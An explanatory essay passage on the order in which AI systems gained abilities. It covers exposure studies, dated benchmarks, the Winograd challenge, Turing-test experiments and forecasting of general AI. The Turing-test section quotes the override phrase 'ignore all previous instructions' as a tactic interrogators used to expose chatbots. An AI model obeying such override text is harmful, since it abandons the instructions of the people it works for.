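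### Language models and the opposite ranking

Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked which occupations language models could affect. They called a task exposed if access to a model would let a person do it in half the time or less, without loss of quality. People and GPT-4 rated thousands of tasks and work activities from O\*NET. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which made GPT-4. The raters distinguished tasks that a model alone could speed up from tasks that would also need new software built around the model.

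The main measure counts a task as half exposed if it is exposed only with extra software. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three are exposed to the model alone, four are exposed only with extra software and three aren't exposed. The job's score is then 3 + (4 × 0.5) = 5 out of 10, or 50%. The score would be 30% if the four tasks that need extra software weren't counted, and 70% if they were counted in full.

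Based on human ratings, writers and authors scored 82.5% on the main measure, interpreters and translators 82.4%, and public relations specialists 80.6%. Occupations that need little preparation, such as dishwashing and preparing food, averaged 6%. Frey and Osborne had used dishwashers and public relations specialists to illustrate the opposite order, in which dishwashers were more at risk because their job takes little social intelligence.

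Among occupations with otherwise similar skills, the new exposure scores were higher for those that relied on writing and programming and lower for those that relied on science and critical thinking. Mathematicians were fully exposed if tasks that needed extra software were counted in full. This means the raters thought a mathematician could do every listed task in half the time, but it doesn't mean that mathematicians could be replaced.

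The two rankings also measure different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether any computer-controlled equipment could do a whole job, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked whether one kind of software could save a worker time. A language model can't wash dishes, so dishwashing jobs had to score low no matter how good robots were. The raters also knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations, and the researchers thought it odd that barbers scored as fairly exposed. The Eloundou study is good evidence that language models can speed up tasks many people had expected to be safe from automation, but it can't show that manual work will be automated last.

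In April 2022, when OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2, the company's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the conventional wisdom ten years earlier had been that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps some day creative work. He added that it now seemed to be happening "in the opposite order". The conventional wisdom he described fairly matches what Frey and Osborne had expected, but Simon and Pinker had both predicted that physical work would be automated late. Altman's remark also holds only for recent AI, since General Motors had installed an industrial robot in the 1960s, long before machines could generate illustrations for magazines.

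### What machines can do and what employers use

Even if a forecast correctly orders the abilities AI will master, jobs may disappear in a different order. Frey and Osborne noted that machines may cost more than low-paid workers, that laws may forbid using the machines, and that the public may refuse to accept them. They added that automating some of a job's tasks can free the worker to spend more time on the rest. Eloundou and colleagues pointed out that a language model saves a lawyer little time if she has to check everything it writes against the original documents.

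These delays can last for decades. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* cites factories' switch from steam power to electricity, which took about 40 years. It argues that people therefore have time to respond to a new ability after it appears and don't need to predict it. That argument seems right for factories, which had to be rebuilt to use electric motors well, but it is less reassuring for office work, where people can start using a new program the same day.

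By 2025, the clearest sign of an effect on employment was among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records and ranked occupations partly by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

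The 13% fall is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 13% of jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 5%, for instance, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 9%.

Other studies from 2025 found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. These results are compatible with the payroll study, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

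It is also hard to tell how much of the gap AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without language models. Allowing for changes at each firm only partly solves this problem, since a firm that needs to save money may cut junior programmers first.

The pattern among young workers is what one would expect if machines mastered writing and programming before manual work, but it could also appear if they mastered both at the same time. This is because a firm can give a thousand office workers a language model within a week, while it would have to buy, install and maintain robots to replace a thousand cleaners.

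## The order in which abilities arrived, and the place of language in it

Dated tests are better evidence of the order in which AI mastered abilities than employment figures, which also depend on what employers choose to buy. The table gives the first year in which a system passed a stated test for each of eleven abilities.

| Ability | Year | System | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | 1994 | Chinook | Winning the world title | Accepted, though the human champion withdrew through illness |
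| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Match against the world champion | Accepted |
| Image classification | 2015 | Deep neural networks | Fewer errors on ImageNet photographs than a practised person | Accepted for this narrow task |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Match against Lee Sedol | Accepted |
| Speech transcription | 2016 | Microsoft's speech recogniser | As few errors as professionals on recorded phone calls | Disputed |
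| Translation | 2018 | Microsoft's Chinese–English translator | Ratings as high as a human translator's on news sentences | Disputed |
| Open conversation | 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Five-minute Turing test against a human rival | Reached for short chats |
| Competition mathematics | 2025 | DeepSeek's and Axiom's programs | Putnam contest | Accepted, though some proofs took longer than students get |
| Research-level mathematics | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and an unreleased OpenAI model | Research-level problems and new theorems | Provisional |
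| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions | Disputed |
| Household manipulation | Not yet | Best documented attempt: Figure's Helix 2.5 | Three chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% of attempts succeeded |

The tests aren't equally strict. GPT-4.5, for instance, only had to seem more human than a student or a paid volunteer. The eleven abilities are ones forecasters argued about, so they aren't a fair sample of what people can do.

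### The disputed years

In October 2016 a Microsoft team reported that its program got 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of telephone conversations, the same rate as the professional transcribers the team had tested. A few months later IBM measured an error rate of 5.1% for other transcribers, so whether the program had matched humans depended on which transcribers it was compared with.

Microsoft's claim about translation had a similar weakness. In 2018 its raters scored machine translations of Chinese news about as highly as professional ones, but they judged one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then showed translators whole articles, the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Raters who see only single sentences can't notice when a translation uses different words for the same thing from one sentence to the next.

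ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The test doesn't measure the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, which mathematicians also need. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are more like real research, but other mathematicians have had little time to assess them.

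The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 have no instructions, so a player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes them, compares a program with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human's actions ÷ program's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

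A program that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%. A total score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a program solved about that share of the levels as efficiently as a very good player, or that it solved every level but used about 26% more actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup where it also kept its earlier reasoning and software condensed long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the setup. But people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score seems a fairer comparison with people, while the lower one is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

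The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the test, had already accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as nobody built them for the test. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That makes 2026 a defensible date for AI's mastery of these games, though they are much simpler than most unfamiliar situations.

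No robot has mastered housework. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published a trial in which its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. They completed the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

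### Where language falls

Language abilities arrived partway through the order. Transcription, translation and conversation are fifth, sixth and seventh in the table, after the board games and image classification and before mathematics, puzzles and housework.

Where conversation falls in the order depends on the standard. If the standard is that millions of people find a program worth talking to, conversation arrived with ChatGPT in late 2022, about three years before machines mastered the Putnam contest. A 2002 bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a much stricter standard, requiring two-hour interviews with each candidate. The five-minute test of 2025 doesn't meet it, so by that standard conversation could still come after research mathematics. But Descartes thought a machine would fail to converse as well as even the dullest person. That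 is a lower standard than fooling a determined examiner for two hours.

### How predicting text produced fluent language

Many of those who expected language to come late assumed that somebody would have to supply a machine with grammar and knowledge of the world. A language model acquires much of both by repeating one exercise billions of times: given the beginning of a passage, predict the next word. (In practice it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

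The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The training procedure then looks up the word that the writer actually used and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 1/8 gives a penalty of 3 bits, and a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit. The procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty. The correct words are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. A model that predicts well can also write, by choosing a probable word, adding it to the passage and predicting again.

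A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and any collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of them, so counting which words have followed which isn't enough to predict the next one. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. What it learns from sentences about peas therefore helps it with sentences about beans. In the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, the network also calculates how much each earlier word should affect the current prediction. This lets a prediction at the end of a page depend on a word at the beginning.

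Bar-Hillel's example shows how learning to predict the next word can teach more than grammar. Suppose a story says that the box was in the pen and that John climbed over the railing to get it. A model that takes the pen to be an enclosure can give "railing" a reasonable probability, but one that takes it to be a writing instrument will give the word a much lower one. The training text doesn't label the right sense of "pen", but using that sense reduces the model's penalty. Getting facts about rivers, motives and prices right also reduces the penalty when those facts help to predict a later word.

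A model can learn about the world without a body because people with bodies have written so much about it. Bar-Hillel thought nobody could compile the encyclopedia that machine translation needs, but much of it already existed, scattered through books and web pages, and nobody had to organize it before models could learn from it.

This way of learning is very inefficient. A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens, while OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens. But text was cheap, and the results of using more of it were predictable. In the same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, with enough data, a model with ten times as many parameters had a penalty about 16% lower. Engineers could improve their models by spending more, without first understanding how language works.

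A program trained only to predict text will continue whatever it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers make it answer by training it further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its replies. Text also has gaps, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. How much those gaps matter became a central question in later arguments about whether such models understand anything.

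### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen and the demonstrators to test whether programs understand language. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test.

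The usual example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The examiner picks one sentence of the pair at random and asks what is too large, or too small. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing, while people score about 95%. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together. For example, a pair about a racing car and a school bus wouldn't qualify if the changed word was "fast".

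For several years programs did little better than guessing. In 2016 six of them entered a competition with 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most entrants had hand-coded the knowledge that the published examples required, which did not help with new ones. The first program to beat chance on the full collection did so only in 2018, with a score of 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

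Language models changed this within a year. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% accuracy on 273 of the sentences by training a language model further on pronoun problems. Another group reached 90.1% in November.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that programs had beaten the challenge without showing common sense. One problem was that some sentences were easier than intended. In one, a tree falls through a roof, and the program must decide whether the "it" that needs to be repaired is the tree or the roof. It could choose correctly just because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These alone can't explain the result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would score only about 57%.

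Yanai Elazar and colleagues found more serious problems in 2021. They argued that the scoring was lax, that the sentences still contained other accidental clues, and that models might have picked up answers from their training text. Stricter scoring gives credit only when a program gets both sentences of a pair right, which reduces a guesser's expected score from 50% to 25%. When they corrected for these problems, the models' scores fell considerably. Models that chose the right noun often failed to choose the right explanation.

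Hofstadter had expected something like this, and warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

The challenge shows that Bar-Hillel and Winograd were right about how people read such sentences, but that a machine may not need to read them the same way. Kocijan and colleagues call it a mistake to assume that a computer must use common sense for a task just because people do. Their verdict deserves weight because two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, were judging their own test. But it applies to the models of 2022 and earlier, so it doesn't establish how much common sense the models of 2026 have.

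### A Turing test with a human rival

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-party arrangement. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The researchers analysed 1,023 games after excluding some others.

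The test is harder for a machine when it has a human rival, because the interrogator has to choose between them and can't give both the benefit of the doubt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which each interrogator talked to only one partner at a time. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time.

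The 2025 experiment included two versions each of GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1. One version received only brief instructions to seem human. The other also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The experiment also included ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The percentages show how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

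| Program | All games | Students | Prolific volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Turing predicted in 1950 that interrogators would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 with its persona only 27% of the time, so it easily met his standard, about 25 years later than he expected. But the standard is low, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly met it when the Prolific volunteers identified it 73% of the time.

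Jones and Bergen set a higher standard, under which a program passes if interrogators can't identify the person more often than they would by guessing. GPT-4.5 with its persona did better than that. Interrogators judged it to be the person in 73% of games, more than the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. This means that they noticed a difference but misread it, since they would have been right in 73% of those games if they had reversed every choice.

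The conversations were also short, and half had eight messages or fewer. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, so a practised interrogator might do much better. But people who knew a lot about language models or used them every day were not consistently better at spotting them.

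The persona also made the test easier for the program, because short replies left fewer chances for mistakes. Descartes's test required a machine to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, and a persona that dismisses hard questions in four words barely attempts that. The experiment is good evidence that machines can pass for people in a short chat, but weak evidence that they understand everything an adult does.

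### Did language leave the other abilities behind?

People interpret this record differently. Some say that language came early and didn't lead to the other abilities. Others say that only the outward form of language came early, or that language did lead to many of the other abilities, but years later.

The view that AI's language ability had outpaced its other abilities looked strongest in the first half of 2026. People had solved all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, but when the test appeared in March, the best model scored 0.37%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI says the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how such a model could fail at games that most people can beat. Such uneven results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine that understood language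 could do everything else.

Part of the gap came from how the games were run and scored. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. Alberto is also mistaken to read 7.8% as fewer than one game in ten, because the scoring formula penalises extra actions as well as failures.

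The rest of the gap closed quickly. The best score in the standard setup rose from 0.37% in March to 30.2% in July (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra). This test is therefore no longer a good example of language advancing faster than other abilities, and the best remaining example is housework.

Figure's trial suggests that text is not enough for housework. Two versions of its model had the same training on the chores, but the one that had first learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for the other. Like language models, robots seem to benefit from learning first from a large and varied collection of data, but they need data about movement. If a robot trained mostly on text, with only a little practice at moving, did housework in strangers' homes as reliably as a person, that would be strong evidence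 against the view that language doesn't bring physical skill.

### Did only the form of language come early?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) can't learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

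They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It can keep up small talk. But when the other speaker faces an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

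In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done. Functional competence also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. In humans, reasoning can survive the loss of formal competence. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. The researchers judged that language models had almost mastered formal competence but were unreliable at functional competence, which often required extra training or added tools.

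In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious. He expected that even a hugely more powerful language model would never learn it. By 2023, language models were getting his example right. It was public by then and may have been in their training text, but they could also handle variations on it.

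LeCun later estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models of the time. He assumed about 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres from the eyes, each carrying about ten bytes a second. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because successive views of a room are nearly identical, while text is much less repetitive. People born blind also learn to talk and reason, with far less visual data.

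Results from 2026 give mixed support to the view that only the form of language came early. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The researcher who made the games thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar puzzles. One would expect this kind of failure from a system that matches patterns without understanding them.

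ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of what was happening. This is much more than producing plausible sentences, though someone could still deny that it is understanding.

Recent models don't disprove the strict form of Bender and Koller's argument, because they learn from pictures, people's ratings and checks on their answers as well as from words. The distinction between formal and functional competence fits the record better, because fluent writing came first and reliable mathematics came after developers added training that rewarded correct answers.

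A stricter version of the Winograd challenge could test whether models still lack understanding. Examiners would write new pairs of sentences, keep them private, require correct answers to both sentences in each pair, and have people judge the models' explanations. If models did as well as people on pairs about many parts of ordinary life, it would be hard to maintain that they have mastered only the form of language, unless this meant only that they have no inner experience of meaning.

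### Did the other abilities follow after a delay?

Systems developed from language models mastered competition mathematics about three years after ChatGPT, and research mathematics and the puzzle games after nearly four. Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about when AI reached adult-level language. If it did so with ChatGPT, his "very short step" from there to everything else has already taken four years and isn't finished. If it did so later, or hasn't fully done so yet, the step may still be short.

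Even so, faster chips, more money and better training methods could have produced these later abilities without help from language. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, became better at Go than any person by playing against itself, given only the rules and no text. A computer can check many mathematical results, as it can the result of a Go game, so the same kind of practice may account for much of the progress in mathematics.

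Some evidence suggests that language did help. A model that can already read mathematics starts with the definitions and methods people have written down, and doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. In the puzzle games, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and Astra described them in logical rules. Both used symbols to solve problems that contained no text. The Dartmouth proposal speculated that people think in a similar way, by manipulating words.

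In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, trained a network with only seven million parameters on coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC-AGI series. The network learned from no text, yet it solved about 45% of the puzzles in that test, more than many large language models of the time. By July 2026, Opus 5 scored 97.5%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the small network was trained only on such puzzles and Opus 5 used vastly more computation.

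A better experiment would train two large systems with the same computation and the same practice on puzzles and proofs, but give only one of them text to read first. If the system without text did much worse, that would be strong evidence that language had helped, whereas if it did just as well, language would not have brought those abilities. Nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of the leading models, probably because it would be very expensive and the system without text would be hard to sell.

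The claim that the other abilities follow after a delay needs a time limit, as does Bostrom's "very short step", and housework is a suitable test. If robots can do housework reliably by 2030, and text-trained models make them much quicker to train, the delay will have been about eight years from ChatGPT. If robots still can't do it in 2040, or succeed with models that learned nothing from text, then physical skill didn't come from language, even if language models have solved many mathematical problems by then.

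## How beliefs about order became beliefs about dates

If general intelligence means having every ability people have, a machine can't have it until it masters the last one. Anyone who predicts when machines will reach general intelligence is also making a claim about whichever ability comes last, even if they don't name it. Bostrom's "very short step" from language to everything else is a claim of this kind.

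### The last ability sets the date

Suppose that a machine needs only three abilities: language, planning and manipulation, meaning the handling of objects. Then

date of general ability = the latest of the three separate dates

A forecaster gives machines a 0.3 chance of mastering language by a certain year, a 0.6 chance of mastering planning and a 0.5 chance of mastering manipulation. If the three are independent, the chance that machines master all three by that year is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. If machines then master language early, only planning and manipulation remain, and the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

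A second forecaster agrees with all three numbers but thinks that a machine with language must have the other abilities too. Her probability for general ability therefore starts at 0.3 and rises to nearly 1 once machines master language.

| | Before machines master language | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities are independent | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Language implies the rest | 0.30 | Nearly 1 |

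The two forecasters agreed about each ability on its own, but after the same news their forecasts differ by 70 percentage points. The second forecaster can avoid her conclusion only by giving up her belief that language is linked to the other abilities, or by denying that the machine has mastered language.

Faster chips and more money help with all real abilities, so those abilities are not independent. If success at one makes success at the others more likely, the first forecaster should start with a probability between 0.09 and 0.30 of having all three. She can't go higher, because having all three is never more likely than having the least likely one.

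The model also shows why it is a mistake to use one hard task to predict when general ability will arrive. If three independent abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the chance that all three arrive by then is 12.5%. For ten independent abilities with a 90% chance each, it is about 35%.

### When chess stood for the rest

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, suggests that early optimism came partly from treating chess as the core of intelligence, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did. Someone who shared that view and accepted the forecast that AI would master chess within ten years had reason to expect general AI soon afterwards.

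Researchers who thought machines would need other, harder abilities were more cautious about dates. In a 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon listed pattern recognition, judgment and insight among the things that were unusually difficult for computers. When Minsky bet on the same panel that an IBM 704 could eventually read printed letters faster than a person, John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

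These cases fit the model, but there are few of them. As Muehlhauser points out, most early publications on AI gave no dates for general intelligence, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

### Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

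This is a demanding test. Even a computer that the judges could not tell from the people would have only a somewhat better than even chance of meeting the ranking condition in a single trial.

Both men explained their reasoning in essays published with the wager (Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*). Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test unless it had fully human intelligence. In his later book *The Singularity Is Near* (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*), he again treated passing the test as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a person's.

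He therefore dated the conversation test by estimating when engineers could reproduce the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020, and brain scans to reveal the brain's methods well within thirty years.

Language models learned to converse from text, without anyone copying the brain. If one of them wins the bet for Kurzweil, he will have been right about the date. But his argument that such a machine must have every other human ability will be weaker, because he expected the machine to be built by copying the brain.

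Kapor also predicted an order. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American college admission exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these depended on recalling facts. Open conversation seemed far harder to him. He was right about the quiz show. IBM's program Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, well before any program passed even a five-minute Turing test against a human rival.

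Kapor's main argument was that people learn mostly from experience and never write most of it down. He thought a machine that had read a whole library would still lack a body, senses and feelings, and that a good judge would expose it. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil agreed that most experience is not book learning, but expected machines to gain experience by interacting with people.

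Kapor and Kurzweil thus nearly agreed on the order. Both believed that a machine would need close to the full range of human abilities before it could pass the Turing test. Kurzweil expected machines to have them by 2029, whereas Kapor found it hard to imagine that they ever would. Predicting a date from a belief about order also requires a belief about how fast machines will improve.

### The Metaculus questions

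By September 2025, 524 people had used Metaculus, a website that combines and scores predictions, to forecast the outcome of the bet. They gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

The site's two most popular AI questions ask when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI and a "general" one. Each defines its target as a list of tests that a single system must pass.

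| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| At least 90% on a large set of Winograd sentences | At least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average |
| A better score than 75% of students in SAT mathematics, from pictures of the pages | At least 90% on a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each |
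| Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed scale model of a car |

The wording for weakly general AI comes from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question also requires a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its answer to a mathematics problem or report its progress in the game. The wording of the harder question's Turing test comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on another forecasting site.

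Both questions follow the maximum model exactly, because the date depends only on the last test to be passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed AI had passed three of the four tests for weakly general AI, with only the Atari game remaining. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT.

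His count is generous. The question requires one system to pass all four tests, and he named three. OpenAI also reported in its GPT-3 paper that the model scored just under 90% on the original Winograd sentences and below 80% on a larger, harder set.

If *Montezuma's Revenge* is the only test left, the forecast for "weakly general AI" has become a forecast of when someone will train a suitable language model to play it and publish the result. That depends partly on whether any laboratory wants to try. The last test to be passed may be the least interesting one, as *Angry Birds* may have been in the expert surveys.

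### How the medians moved

The median forecast date for weakly general AI has changed far more than the tests have. Alexander reports that it started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years, and fell sharply around April 2022. The Decoder reports a fall from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Metaculus' own list of questions showed a median of September 2027 at one point in 2026.

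Google's April 2022 paper on its language model PaLM showed that larger models were still improving predictably. One forecaster said he had changed his mind because Google could now "massively improve the performance of their models on any NLP benchmark", meaning any test of language processing. This was a good reason to predict earlier dates for the Turing test and the Winograd sentences, but it applied to the whole list only if language was the main obstacle or if progress in language would carry over to the game.

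The following month DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was more direct evidence about a unified system, but the two results came so close together that nobody can tell how much of the fall each caused.

The median forecast for general AI has also moved in both directions. It was April 2030 in February 2025 (Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020). By late October it had moved out to June 2033 (question page by the Metaculus user Anthony, 2020), and in 2026 it moved back to November 2030.

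The medians also indicate which test forecasters expected AI to pass last. In September 2025, the site's median for a long, adversarial Turing test was April 2029. In October, the median for the general AI question, which includes a similar test, was June 2033. The two dates should have been close if forecasters expected conversation to come last, so the four-year gap suggests that they expected another test to take longer, most likely the car model, the only one that needs hands. Only 174 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

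Other questions are directly about the time between one ability and the rest. Metaculus (2022) gives a median of 1.33 years, or 16 months, between passing the silver Turing test and general AI, based on 41 forecasters. This estimates how long Bostrom's short step would take. If GPT-4.5 passed the silver test in March 2025, as Mollick's count implies, general AI would arrive around July 2026 by that median.

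For a third question, people estimated how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the 2026 median was 28.1 months. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the same site's median for general AI. Medians don't add exactly, especially when some people expect very long delays, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence. But it would still be odd for one person to hold all three views, since a superintelligent machine could presumably build a model car, as the general AI question requires.

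### What a definition leaves out

The weakly general AI question does not require the AI to do physical work. Leaving out an ability changes the date only if that ability might have come last. In the example with three abilities, omitting manipulation from the definition raises the starting chance from 0.09 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and raises the chance once machines have mastered language from 0.3 to 0.6.

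The word "most" in a definition can have an even larger effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If "most" meant any two of the three abilities in the example, the slowest ability would no longer matter, and the chance would be 0.45, five times the chance of having all three.

There are good reasons to use definitions that omit physical work. A government worried about computer attacks, for instance, needs to know when machines will be able to write dangerous software, even if they can't yet do physical tasks. But a forecast based on such a definition can't be compared directly with the answers to Grace's survey question about every task. If the first gives 2030 and the second gives 2047, the forecasters may still agree about when machines will master each ability.

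### Animals, brains and computers

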